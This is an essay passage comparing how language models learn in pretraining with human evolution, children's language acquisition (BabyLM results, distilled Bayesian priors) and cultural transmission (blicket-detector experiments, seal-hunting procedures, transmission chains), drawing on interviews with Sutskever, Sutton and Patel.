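But knowing how people would judge something is different from using that judgment to decide what to do. EVR could discuss the merits of each restaurant in detail, but this didn't help him choose one. Sutskever described a failure in coding models that looks a little similar. A user reports a bug, and the model apologises profusely and introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model apologises again and brings back the first. It has learned well how people express regret, but expressing it doesn't stop the model from repeating a mistake, as regret is meant to. This is only an anecdote, and Sutskever explained it differently, suggesting that reinforcement learning may have made the models too narrow or that developers may have trained them too closely on the tests. Newer models may also have stopped doing it.

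Another problem is that text contains the evaluations of many people who disagree. To predict both a casino brochure and a gambler's memoir, a network has to represent opposite judgments of the same bet. While an animal acts on a single set of rewards, its own, a pretrained model can produce either judgment, depending on the prompt. Nothing in next-token prediction makes it prefer one, so Sutton's complaint that language models have no goal applies here. Post-training can favour some evaluations over others, and it may need little data to do so if the model already represents them all.

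Neither Sutskever nor Patel cited an experiment on a model that would decide between them, but the studies of brain damage suggest a possible design. Researchers would first search a network's internal activity for a signal that tracks how well a long task is going, before the result is known. They would then disable that signal, as Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads, and see whether the model made worse choices while still solving short puzzles as well as before. They would need to do this both before and after post-training. If the signal already guided choices in a model that had only read text, Patel would be right that pretraining can provide a working value function. If the signal was present in that model but had no effect until reinforcement learning, the model would have learned what people value from text but needed rewards to act on it.

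## Children and language models compared as learners

Sutskever thinks pretraining is meant to do what both childhood and evolution do for people. In some ways childhood is the more natural comparison, since a child, like a model, starts without knowing any language and learns one from the people around it. But a child needs far fewer words to learn a language than a model does.

### How many words each of them gets

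*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates a young child's input from recordings in which children heard an average of 3,600 words an hour. At eight hours a day from the first birthday to the fifth, that comes to

4 × 365 × 8 × 3,600 ≈ 42 million words

The article calls this figure conservative because children hear language for almost all their waking hours. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million words by the age of five, an age at which several studies suggest that children handle syntax much as adults do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) says that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words.

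BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which its organisers treat as roughly the number a 13-year-old has heard. At 3,600 words an hour, a child would reach that total before turning 11, so the limit is a round number rather than a firm ceiling on what a child hears.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child at five | 42 to 50 million | about 0.5 |
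| Young teenager, on BabyLM's assumption | 100 million | 1 |
| Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 14,000 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| DeepSeek's larger V4 model | 33 trillion | 330,000 |

A token is often only part of a word, so the ratio in words is lower for Llama 3, perhaps 110,000. A child who heard words at the rate in those recordings would still need about a million years to hear all of Llama 3's training text.

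The ratio compares what the two learners receive, which may be very different from what they need. From its 15 trillion tokens, Llama 3 also learned a good deal of organic chemistry and tax law, which children are not expected to know. Comparing children and models as learners requires knowing how good a model becomes when trained on as many words as a child receives, and what other input the child gets at the same time.

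### What the word count leaves out

A child who hears the word "cup" may be looking at a cup, holding it, or trying to get someone to fill it. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* describes word learning as combining hearing with seeing, touching and pointing. This extra information helps, but it doesn't settle what a word means. In a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. Quine, someone points at a rabbit in a field and says "Gavagai". The word could mean the rabbit, the field or the rabbit's colour.

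The *Consensus Paper* on situated and embodied language acquisition argues that people mostly talk to children about their immediate surroundings, and that children learn language face to face. It suggests that adult-like word meanings depend on many such experiences, starting from birth. But it acknowledges that researchers have not found the relevant effects of bodily experience in younger children, or have not looked for them.

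Children can also learn by using language to get things. A toddler who asks for a cup and gets a spoon learns from the result and can try again, whereas a model makes no requests during pretraining and so can't learn this way.

How much conversation matters is less clear. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that mere exposure to speech isn't enough. But adults rarely speak to Tseltal infants, and Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that these infants still knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing other people. Overhearing still provides more information than reading a transcript, because an infant who overhears a greeting can usually see who has just arrived.

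If this extra input carries much of the information, children are less remarkable learners than the word count makes them look. But it probably can't account for the whole gap, because children born blind also learn to talk, though with the help of touch, action and conversation.

### BabyLM and what 100 million words can teach a network

BabyLM began in 2023 and has two main tracks, which limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. Entrants may choose their own text and design their own network. The standard test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys to the car are here" and "The keys to the car is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

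In Bazin and colleagues' review of the first three rounds and related studies, GPT-BERT has the best scores on BLiMP, with 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. It learns to fill in missing words as well as to predict the next one. Individual people scored close to 90 per cent on the same test, and their pooled judgments scored 96 per cent.

That gap is small for such a large difference in data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, even report that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. So most of what a large model gains from its trillions of tokens must be something other than the grammar that BLiMP tests. The small models fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of everyday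 knowledge they scored close to 50 per cent, about what guessing would give.

BLiMP also overstates the small models' grasp of grammar, because it mostly covers constructions that are common in any text. Linguists who study how children learn grammar are more interested in rare ones. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who had met only short questions might reasonably conclude that the rule is to move the first one, and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with endless wrong grammars of this kind, and that they reach the right one because they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Such constraints would be an evolved prior specific to language.

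Models trained on small amounts of text do badly on such constructions. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored 65 per cent on a test of them after training on 10 million words. On forming questions it was barely better than chance, and it did no better after training on 50 million words. In another experiment, networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not learn the rule that English speakers use. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models' results neither refute Chomsky's argument, as some researchers claim they do, nor prove it.

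The models also had some advantages over a child:

- Entrants could pass over the same text many times. Since 2025 the organisers have capped this at ten passes, which still means up to a billion words of reading in the larger track.
- Much of the text is nothing like what a toddler hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first round's official text was developmentally plausible, and GPT-BERT's winning version in 2024 trained on a mixture with only about 10 per cent speech to children.

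Training the models on text closer to what children hear might not have helped. Bazin and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of children's conversations as from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, and they find no consistent benefit from speech in other studies. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. It could also be that speech helps children mainly because of what is happening around them when they hear it, which a transcript leaves out.

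BabyLM has tried to add some of what text-only training leaves out. One track paired text with images, and another, in 2025, allowed a larger model to act as a teacher. In that track's winning entry, the small model completed stories and the teacher scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that no entry with a teacher beat the text-only models in the 100-million-word track, and that no entry with images beat the organisers' own baselines. The organisers have now merged both tracks into the main ones, partly because so few people entered.

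These results are weak evidence about whether sight and conversation help a child. A captioned photograph of a cup conveys much less than seeing and handling one, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made image data they supplied may have limited how well entrants did.

Changes to the network and its training objective have helped more. In the third round, the organisers trained GPT-2 and several versions of GPT-BERT for ten passes over the same 100 million words. GPT-2 averaged 55.4 on the language tasks, and the GPT-BERT versions averaged between 57.8 and 63.0. All of them started from random weights, so the difference came from how they were built and trained. But no new entry in that track beat the best GPT-BERT, so progress there may be slowing. The fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese, will end with a workshop in late October 2026.

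Charpentier and colleagues also found that models of this size don't learn reliably from examples in a prompt. Pretraining on about as much text as a child encounters apparently doesn't produce this ability, which is what makes the comparison with evolution attractive. Some of the trillions of tokens used to train larger models may therefore go into making them able to learn, an ability children already have from evolution.

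### A network that gets its prior first

BabyLM can't test this idea, because its networks have to learn everything from the same limited training data. If a network does worse than a child, we can't tell whether it lacked a good starting point, a good way of learning, or sensory experience, such as seeing a cup. A more direct test would put a network through an evolution-like stage, then train it on a small amount of data and compare it with an otherwise identical network that had skipped the first stage.

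McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started with a Bayesian model, which assigns a prior probability to every possible language before it receives any data. The languages are artificial sets of strings built from simple operations, such as joining two pieces together or repeating a piece. One language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English can keep adding phrases, as in "the vase on the table in the library". Languages that need fewer operations get a higher probability, so the prior favors simple rules.

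To transfer this preference to a network, the researchers drew thousands of languages from the Bayesian model. For each language, a copy of the network trained on some of the strings and then took a test on others. With a single training step, the procedure is

θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ′)

Here θ is the network's starting weights, θ′ is the copy's weights after training, and α and β are step sizes. The first line is ordinary learning. The second adjusts the starting weights so that a copy trained from them will perform better. The copy is then discarded, and a new copy learns the next language from the adjusted weights.

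McCoy and Griffiths used an outer loop that rewarded performance after learning, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues' work on the genomic bottleneck rewarded skill before learning. In ordinary pretraining, any gain in learning ability is a by-product.

In tests on 56 artificial languages that were kept out of the first stage, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same score. The network with the distilled prior needed about as many as the Bayesian model, although it had the same architecture as the ordinary network and learned each language by the same procedure. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model could take up to seven days.

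That speed let the researchers train the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, which was too much for the Bayesian model to handle. The network with the prior did better than the ordinary one on recursion (nesting phrases inside phrases) and on priming, in which a recent sentence makes a similar one more likely.

An evolution-like stage can therefore make a network learn from less data, but the size of the effect makes it harder to explain children's learning this way. The tenfold reduction in data is large, but it was for tiny artificial languages, and the gap between a child and Llama 3 is more than ten thousand times larger than that. The researchers also chose the prior themselves, and they stress that they are making no claim about how humans acquired theirs. Their method worked less well on transformers than on an older recurrent design.

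In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) dispute that McCoy and Griffiths' network acquired a prior at all. A Bayesian learner weighs its preference for simple rules against the data throughout learning. The network only starts from favourable weights, and nothing in its later training rewards simplicity. For the comparison with evolution, this disagreement is partly about how to define "prior". Any head start an animal gets from its genes is a prior in the broad sense, whether or not it works like Bayes' rule.

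The experiments by Well and colleagues are harder to dismiss. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for about 50, it fitted the training strings increasingly well but predicted new strings less accurately. The effect was clearest in languages with a wide variety of possible strings, where memorising the examples helped little.

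They also looked at a language in which every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths' measure, but that measure covers only the 25 most common strings. When Well and colleagues tested strings with up to 1,000 As, the network ended them correctly only up to 38 As and ended longer ones too early. The Bayesian model had learned the actual rule, which works for any length.

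Strings that long are very rare, because in this language each extra A makes a string only two-thirds as likely. A string with more than 38 As would come up about once in five million draws, so the error has almost no effect on ordinary predictions. It still shows that the network had only an approximation of the Bayesian model's rule. Networks of this type can count perfectly with the right weights, so the network's design did not cause the error.

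The overfitting matters more, because children go on hearing their language for years without getting worse at its grammar, whereas this network lost its early advantage as training continued. However, Well and colleagues trained it on the same 10 or 100 strings dozens of times, and children hear far more sentences than that. Neither of their experiments used English, where far more text is available and a network is less likely to memorise it. The experiment still supports the idea that a good starting point reduces the data needed, but it suggests that this may not be enough if the way of learning stays the same.

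### Sutskever's argument for a better way of learning

Sutskever argued in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, that humans have a better way of learning than language models do. He accepted that evolution explains a lot about our older skills. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so we may have an "unbelievable prior" for both. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they already have excellent vision. Sutskever was excited about cars at five, and he is pretty sure he could recognise them well enough to drive at that age, though he had spent most of his time in his parents' house and hadn't seen much variety.

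This explanation doesn't cover mathematics and programming, which are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them. Yet people learn JavaScript, for example, from very little data compared with a model, and in Sutskever's view they learn it more robustly. He concluded that humans "might have just better machine learning, period". He agreed with Patel that models already beat the average person at language, mathematics and coding, but said the average person is still better at learning them.

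He initially put language on the same list, then put more emphasis on mathematics and coding. That was wise, because people have been talking for long enough that selection could have favoured children who learned to talk easily. BabyLM's results are therefore only weak support for his argument, since a child's advantage in learning language could come from an evolved prior, a better learning method, or both.

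The comparison should also account for what each learner already knows. Someone who takes up programming at 15 has already spent 15 years learning to read, plan and follow instructions, so they should be compared with a pretrained model learning a new programming language rather than a network with random weights. Patel raised a similar issue when Sutskever described a student who got very good at competitive programming after only 100 hours of practice. Patel asked what the student had been doing before that, and Sutskever answered that such people have "it". His answer doesn't explain whether "it" comes from genes, upbringing or a learning rule.

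The most serious objection is that new skills may reuse old abilities. Amodei told Patel that we get many of our priors from evolution, and a prior doesn't have to be about the subject it helps with. McCoy and Griffiths' network learned its preferences from strings of As and Bs, and those preferences carried over to English. Similarly, a brain that evolved to plan sequences of actions, keep track of quantities and follow nested sentences could use those abilities for algebra or programming. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn, so it isn't surprising if they suit us.

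I think this defeats the step from "too recent for evolution" to "no evolved prior". But the same reply could be given for any skill that people learn quickly, because one can always think of some ancient ability that it resembles. To be useful, the reply should also predict what people will learn slowly. Karpathy pointed out a little evidence of this kind: people are far worse than models at memorising random strings, so human efficiency seems to depend on the material having the sort of structure we expect. A controlled comparison would teach people and pretrained models several invented subjects, some built on familiar ideas such as space and quantity and others on arbitrary rules. If people kept their lead over the models on the arbitrary subjects, Sutskever would have a much stronger case.

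The two explanations, a better prior and a better learning method, also become harder to tell apart as the prior becomes more general. An inherited preference that helps with grammar, algebra and JavaScript is close to a method of learning. The difference still matters to developers, who could put a prior into a network's starting weights but would have to change the training procedure to get a better method. Well and colleagues' results give Sutskever some support here. The Bayesian model, which applied its preference for simple rules throughout learning, found the right rule for As and Bs, but the network, which had that preference only in its starting weights and then learned by gradient descent, did not.

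Sutskever said he had opinions about what the better method is, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. He also raised the possibility that human neurons do more computation than we think, in which case people might learn more from each example by doing more computation on it. Based on some estimates, BabyLM's organisers think it unlikely that their entrants use more computation than a child's brain. More computation did go with better scores in the 2024 round, when entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. In 2025, when the number of repetitions was limited, the link was weak in the text-only tracks. So extra computation may help a learner that has little data, but ordinary training doesn't seem able to use much of it.

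Earlier in the interview, Sutskever said that it is hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that he didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. Patel then suggested two candidates, evolution and the first 13 to 18 years of life. Sutskever saw similarities to both, but said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has, knows much less, and yet knows it "much more deeply somehow", without making the mistakes that models make. That last claim is an impression, and he gave no test results for it.

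If he is right that pretraining tries to do both jobs, the ratio of 150,000 isn't a fair measure of how badly models learn, because part of Llama 3's training text made up for the lack of a starting point that a child gets from its genes. To correct for this, we would need to know how many words that starting point is worth. The only experiment here that measured the value of a prior found a factor of about ten, and that was for a prior two researchers wrote themselves.

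## The case for pretraining as cultural transmission

Pretraining looks more like cultural inheritance than like evolution or lifetime learning when we compare what is learned. Much of what Llama 3 learned from its 15 trillion tokens, such as organic chemistry and tax law, is not in human genes, and no child could discover it alone. People developed this knowledge over many generations, and each generation wrote down what it knew for the next.

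### Models as libraries and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model is a technology that lets people use information others have accumulated, and that people who debate whether such models are intelligent agents have misunderstood the models. They group large models with writing, print and internet search, and also with markets, bureaucracies and elections, which summarise what millions of people know or want.

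Farrell and colleagues take the example of a market price from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Someone who buys copper doesn't need to know about a strike at a distant mine, because the price already reflects it. But the price leaves out nearly everything else about how people produced the copper. Farrell and colleagues think models lose information in a similar way. Training condenses an enormous body of text, keeping many of its patterns and losing much of the detail. Users can then do things with the model that would be hard to do with the original documents, such as turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors.

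On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot seems like a person because people take in information more easily from a character. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

If this view is right, the user receives the culture and the model only transmits it. Comparing how many words a model and a child need in order to learn would then make little sense, because the model's role would be closer to a library's than to a learner's.

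But the origin of a model's knowledge can't settle whether the model is an agent, since a chemist also learned most of her chemistry from other people. The argument therefore depends on what else language models lack. Farrell and colleagues say that people and other animals perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They attribute hallucinations, language models' fluent false statements, to the lack of any conception of truth and falsity.

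They accept that an artificial system could have these abilities one day, and note that some robotics researchers are working on it. But they think such systems are a long way off, and that making current models larger won't produce them. Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four authors, repeated the main claim in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

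### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) calls language models cultural technologies and contrasts them with children. It distinguishes passing on what other people know from finding out what is true. Someone can pass on a recipe, a proof or a rumour accurately without knowing whether it is any good. To find something out, a person has to compare a belief with what happens in the world and change the belief if the two don't match. A culture needs both, because people can only pass on useful knowledge that someone first discovered.

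The pretraining objective fits transmitting what people say better than finding out what is true. If many web pages repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, a network gets a lower loss on such pages by predicting the myth than by always predicting the correction. But knowing what is true can also help with prediction, since the best way to predict the last line of a correctly worked sum is to do the sum. A model trained on this objective might therefore still learn to find things out, and Yiu and her colleagues tested whether models could.

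### Choosing an unusual tool

One task was to choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom, or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is associated with a compass in most people's minds and in most text, but the teapot is the one that can be traced to make a circle. A system that only reproduced common associations should be good at choosing the object that goes best with a compass, but bad at choosing the one to use in its place.

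*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) reports that people scored 84.9 per cent on the question about association and GPT-4 83.3 per cent. On the question about use, adults scored 95.7 per cent, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and GPT-3.5 58.9. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

Gjerde and colleagues interpret the scores differently. The gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children, yet nobody took it as a sign that children struggle to innovate. Random guessing would have got only a third of the answers right.

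They then wrote 20 new problems, so that the models couldn't have seen the answers in training, and added a second misleading object to each. One problem was to sweep a floor without a broom, using a wig, a bucket, laundry detergent or an irrelevant object. GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, which it described as a hair accessory. GPT-4o, a newer model, chose it every time when the prompt told it to evaluate each object first, and pointed out that the strands could work like bristles. In a second experiment, GPT-4o scored 86.0 per cent with that instruction and British adults scored 88.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding five more wrong options to each problem reduced the adults' score to 79.1 per cent and GPT-4o's, this time without the instruction, to 71.0 per cent.

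Text may leave out some of what people learn by handling objects. When asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80 per cent of adults chose the ruler. Both GPT models did very badly on this problem and tended to choose the peeler, on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that a person may need to have handled such things to know that a ruler is thin and hard enough to cut a soft vegetable. People rarely write this kind of knowledge down, so it is probably missing from a cultural record. However, this was only one of 20 problems, the models are now old, and no children took the new test.

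### Finding a hidden rule

The other experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. The learner has to work out which objects are "blickets". Depending on the rule, the machine lights up for any single blicket or only for two together. The learner can't find out which objects are blickets by reading, because the experimenter decides.

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 children aged four and five at a science museum a virtual blicket detector with three objects. On average, the children lit up the machine within 30 seconds but kept experimenting for several minutes. Afterwards, they were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made mistakes.

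*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model, on written descriptions of similar machines. The models were also given a full set of test results for the new machine, so they didn't have to explore. GPT-3 found the blickets each time but also named between one and seven wrong objects. The models did better at identifying the rule, which they got right in five of six answers when the earlier demonstrations had shown both rules. There is no comparable result for the children, because the researchers thought it too hard to get a meaningful answer about the rule from them. The language models gave only 12 answers in the whole test.

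Later work seemed to confirm the weakness. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested another Google model, LaMDA, on tasks from developmental psychology, and it did worst on causal reasoning. The paper suggested that learning to reason about causes may require exploring the real world and that language alone can't teach it.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which language models reliably worked out the rule when one blicket was enough to turn on a machine but failed when the machine needed two. Adults had made the same mistake in earlier experiments, in which preschool children did better. This somewhat supports the cultural comparison, because a model that had absorbed adults' assumptions from their writing should share their bias.

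More recent models have done much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, a team that includes Gopnik, let adults and six language models choose their own tests of a machine with four objects. Any of the 16 possible sets of objects could be the causes, under either of two rules, which makes 32 explanations. The researchers measured what each test contributed in bits:

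information gained = log₂(explanations left before the test / explanations left after it)

A test that rules out half of the possible explanations provides one bit of information, so narrowing 32 explanations to one requires five bits. The rule that requires two objects is harder to discover because, when the machine lights up with objects A and B on it, A alone might be responsible, or B alone, or both might be necessary. The table shows the share of attempts that identified both the objects and the rule.

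| | One object is enough | Two objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. When it succeeded on the harder rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for the adults who succeeded. Samiei and colleagues defined "top" humans as people who had answered perfectly, so no model could have beaten them, though the paper emphasises that even strong models generally stayed below this group on the harder rule. A better reason for caution is that each model's 24 attempts at a rule used six arrangements of objects, four times each. The study included no children, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with a four-year-old.

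GPT-5's result is evidence against the idea that language models can only transmit existing knowledge. It chose experiments, looked at the results and arrived at facts that were not in any document. The discovery was very small, and GPT-5 presumably owed its general approach to experiments to what people have written about them, but the same is true of most scientists.

The result doesn't show that pretraining alone can produce this ability. DeepSeek's reasoning model did much better than its chat model, and developers create reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Pretraining might mainly pass on what people know, and models might learn much of the skill of finding things out during later training.

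The mathematical results that AI companies claimed for their models in 2026 could be a harder test. A correct proof of an open problem would count against "transmission only", because nobody had found the proof before and so nobody could have passed it on. A proof-checking program can verify a formal proof, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is only a claim until other mathematicians have checked it. Even verified proofs would not refute the whole thesis. When Patel mentioned models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that finding a proof is more like planning, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience.

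### The seal hunters

In the experiments, copying counts as the easier and less impressive activity. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, gives it a much larger role in human success. Patel explained Henrich's view to Sutton with the example of hunting seals in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal, kill it, and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could reason out the whole procedure, so young people have to copy their elders. They may then make small changes, which is how the knowledge accumulates.

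Copying matters so much because it spares the learner a long search. Suppose the hunt has ten steps, a hunter could do each in five ways, and only one combination ends in a safe meal. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, so trying a new one every day could take more than 26,000 years. A learner who copies a working procedure has it straight away, and can look for improvements by changing one step at a time, which leaves only 40 variants to try. Real hunting is more forgiving, since a hunter can tell that he has found a seal before he knows whether the meat is safe, but a long enough procedure would still take more than a lifetime to find by trial and error.

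Henrich's account also blurs the distinction between transmission and truth. The elders may not know why a step matters, but it will survive if people who leave it out fall ill and others copy those who stay healthy. A culture can accumulate practices that work in this way, even though most of its members only pass them on. Pretraining takes in the results of this process but doesn't take part in it. A network that learns how to prepare seal meat cannot discover that a step is unnecessary, and any improvement a finished model made would reach later models only if someone put it in their training data.

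### Whether children learn by imitation

When Patel said that children at first learn by imitation, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes, and nobody gives them examples of which movements to make. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it can't see what her throat is doing and has to find the movements itself. Sutton said that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but not for imitation. He considers school an exception that nobody should base a theory on.

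Sutton allows that a child may aim to reproduce what someone else did. He denies only that anyone supplies the correct action itself, as pretraining does at every token. For a language model, the example and the action hardly differ, because both are made of tokens, whereas a child has to translate what it sees and hears into movements of its own body. Imitation is therefore much simpler for a language model than for a child, and Sutton is right that pretraining is a poor description of how infants learn to move.

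"No imitation" is too strong a claim about children in general, though. Developmental psychologists have found that preschool children often copy more than they need to, which they call over-imitation. If an adult taps a puzzle box with a stick before opening it, many children will tap it too, even when they can see that the tap does nothing. Chimpanzees are more likely to leave out the tap. Over-imitation makes sense if children grow up around procedures like the seal hunt, where skipping steps that seem pointless may get a learner poisoned. Researchers still disagree about whether newborns copy facial expressions, however, so it was reasonable for Sutton to ask Patel about the first six months.

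Children can also learn from a demonstration without copying it. In Kosoy and colleagues' museum study, all the children watched a video of two other machines before trying a new machine with new objects, so they had nothing to copy directly. Children whose video showed that a machine might need one object or two tried about 5.4 different combinations, while those who saw an uninformative video tried about 3.8. The informative video apparently gave children an idea of what was possible, and they explored more thoroughly as a result.

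Samiei and colleagues had one group of adults choose tests while another group watched the same tests and results. A network in pretraining is always in the watchers' position. With the harder rule, 69 per cent of those who chose the tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. Guessing among 16 sets would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, so the watchers had learned a good deal, but less than those who chose the tests.

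Patel argued that researchers should try to understand what makes humans special, because no other animal can make semiconductors. Sutton replied that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He agreed with Henrich's account when Patel described it, but called culture "a small thing on top of" trial-and-error learning and prediction.

These claims seem to be about different things. Imitation may add little to the ways animals learn and still supply most of what an engineer knows. An Arctic hunter and a visitor from the tropics learn by trial and error equally well, but only the hunter has learned from others how to get food in the Arctic.

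Sutton's stronger point is that people learn from experience first and add culture to that, whereas developers start with the culture and add trial and error afterwards. Kosoy and colleagues compared language models with algorithms that had only trial and error. These algorithms learned the blicket machines they had practised on, over as many as three million steps, but did badly on rules that the researchers had held back. The researchers admit that there were very few rules to learn from, and these programs lacked the starting point that evolution gives a child. So the result doesn't refute Sutton, but it shows that reward and practice aren't enough to make a program learn like a four-year-old.

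### How well the comparison fits

Cultural inheritance explains what pretraining passes on better than evolution or lifetime learning does. A culture passes on the vocabulary of a language and the history of the French Revolution, which are not encoded in genes and which no individual could rediscover. The cultural source of the training data also explains some of a model's weaknesses. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, and they worry that this could make culture more uniform.

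Pretraining is less like cultural transmission in how the learning happens. A young hunter can choose to learn from whoever catches the most seals. The pretraining loss counts every token equally, whoever wrote it, so a network learns to predict a bad hunter's writing as carefully as a good hunter's. Developers choose which text to include, much as parents choose a child's school, but the network doesn't choose whom to learn from. It may learn to tell experts from amateurs, since they write differently, but the user decides whether to ask for an expert's answer.

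People also teach by correcting mistakes, as when a parent adjusts a child's grip on a harpoon. Writers can't do this for a network in pretraining, because they finished their texts before it made its first mistake. A hunter also finds out whether he has copied well when he tries to catch a seal, while the network's only feedback is whether it predicted the next word in a description of the hunt.

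Post-training supplies some of the teaching and practice that pretraining lacks. Demonstrations and ratings are a kind of teaching, and reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on whether the code it writes runs. A defender of the comparison could reasonably say that pretraining is the copying stage and practice comes later, as it often does for people.

The objection that cultural transmission needs someone to receive it is harder to answer. A book about seal hunting is useful to a reader who can see, plan and remember, and who knows what it is like to be hungry. Genes and years of experience produced that reader before the book arrived. Pretraining starts with random weights, and a network in that state can do nothing with a book. The same text that contains the knowledge must also create the ability to use it, which no culture has to do for its children. That ability includes grammar,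 keeping track of who is speaking, and learning from examples in a prompt.

Culture changes the people who receive it. A child who learns to read can then learn from books, and written numbers let people do sums they couldn't do in their heads. But reading builds on a child's existing ability to see and understand speech, so these changes reduce the difference without removing it.

Pretraining's two jobs, building the ability to learn and handing down knowledge, are also separable. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned to predict real languages from context after training only on the output of random programs. It had become able to learn from human text without receiving any human culture. This part of pretraining looks more like the work of evolution, or of a child's first years, than like handing down knowledge.

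Farrell and colleagues can avoid the objection because the receiver in their account is the user, who had a working mind before opening the chatbot. But their account then places cultural transmission in people's use of a finished model, and pretraining corresponds to building the library. This comparison leaves out the abilities a model can gain from pretraining, such as answering questions about its texts or working out which two objects turn on a machine, which a library doesn't normally gain when its shelves are filled.

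## Models trained on the text of earlier models

A culture lasts because each generation learns from the one before. Language models have begun to learn from earlier models in a similar way. Chatbots write some of the web pages that later models train on, and developers also generate training text on purpose, as DeepSeek did when it trained V4 to reproduce the output of several specialist models. If pretraining passes on a culture, it matters what happens to that culture after several rounds of training.

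### Transmission chains with people and with ChatGPT

Psychologists study this process with transmission chains, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's input, as in the children's game of telephone. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) taught people an "alien" language for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, moving horizontally, bouncing or spiralling. The first person in a chain studied random names for 14 of the pictures and then named all 27. The next person studied a sample of those answers, and so on through ten people. None of them guessed that their answers were being passed on.

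The languages became much easier to learn, mostly because they lost words. After ten people, each of the four chains had between two and five names left. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally had become "tuge" and everything that spiralled had become "poi". People could therefore correctly name pictures they had never seen, but they could no longer use the language to distinguish a red square from a blue one.

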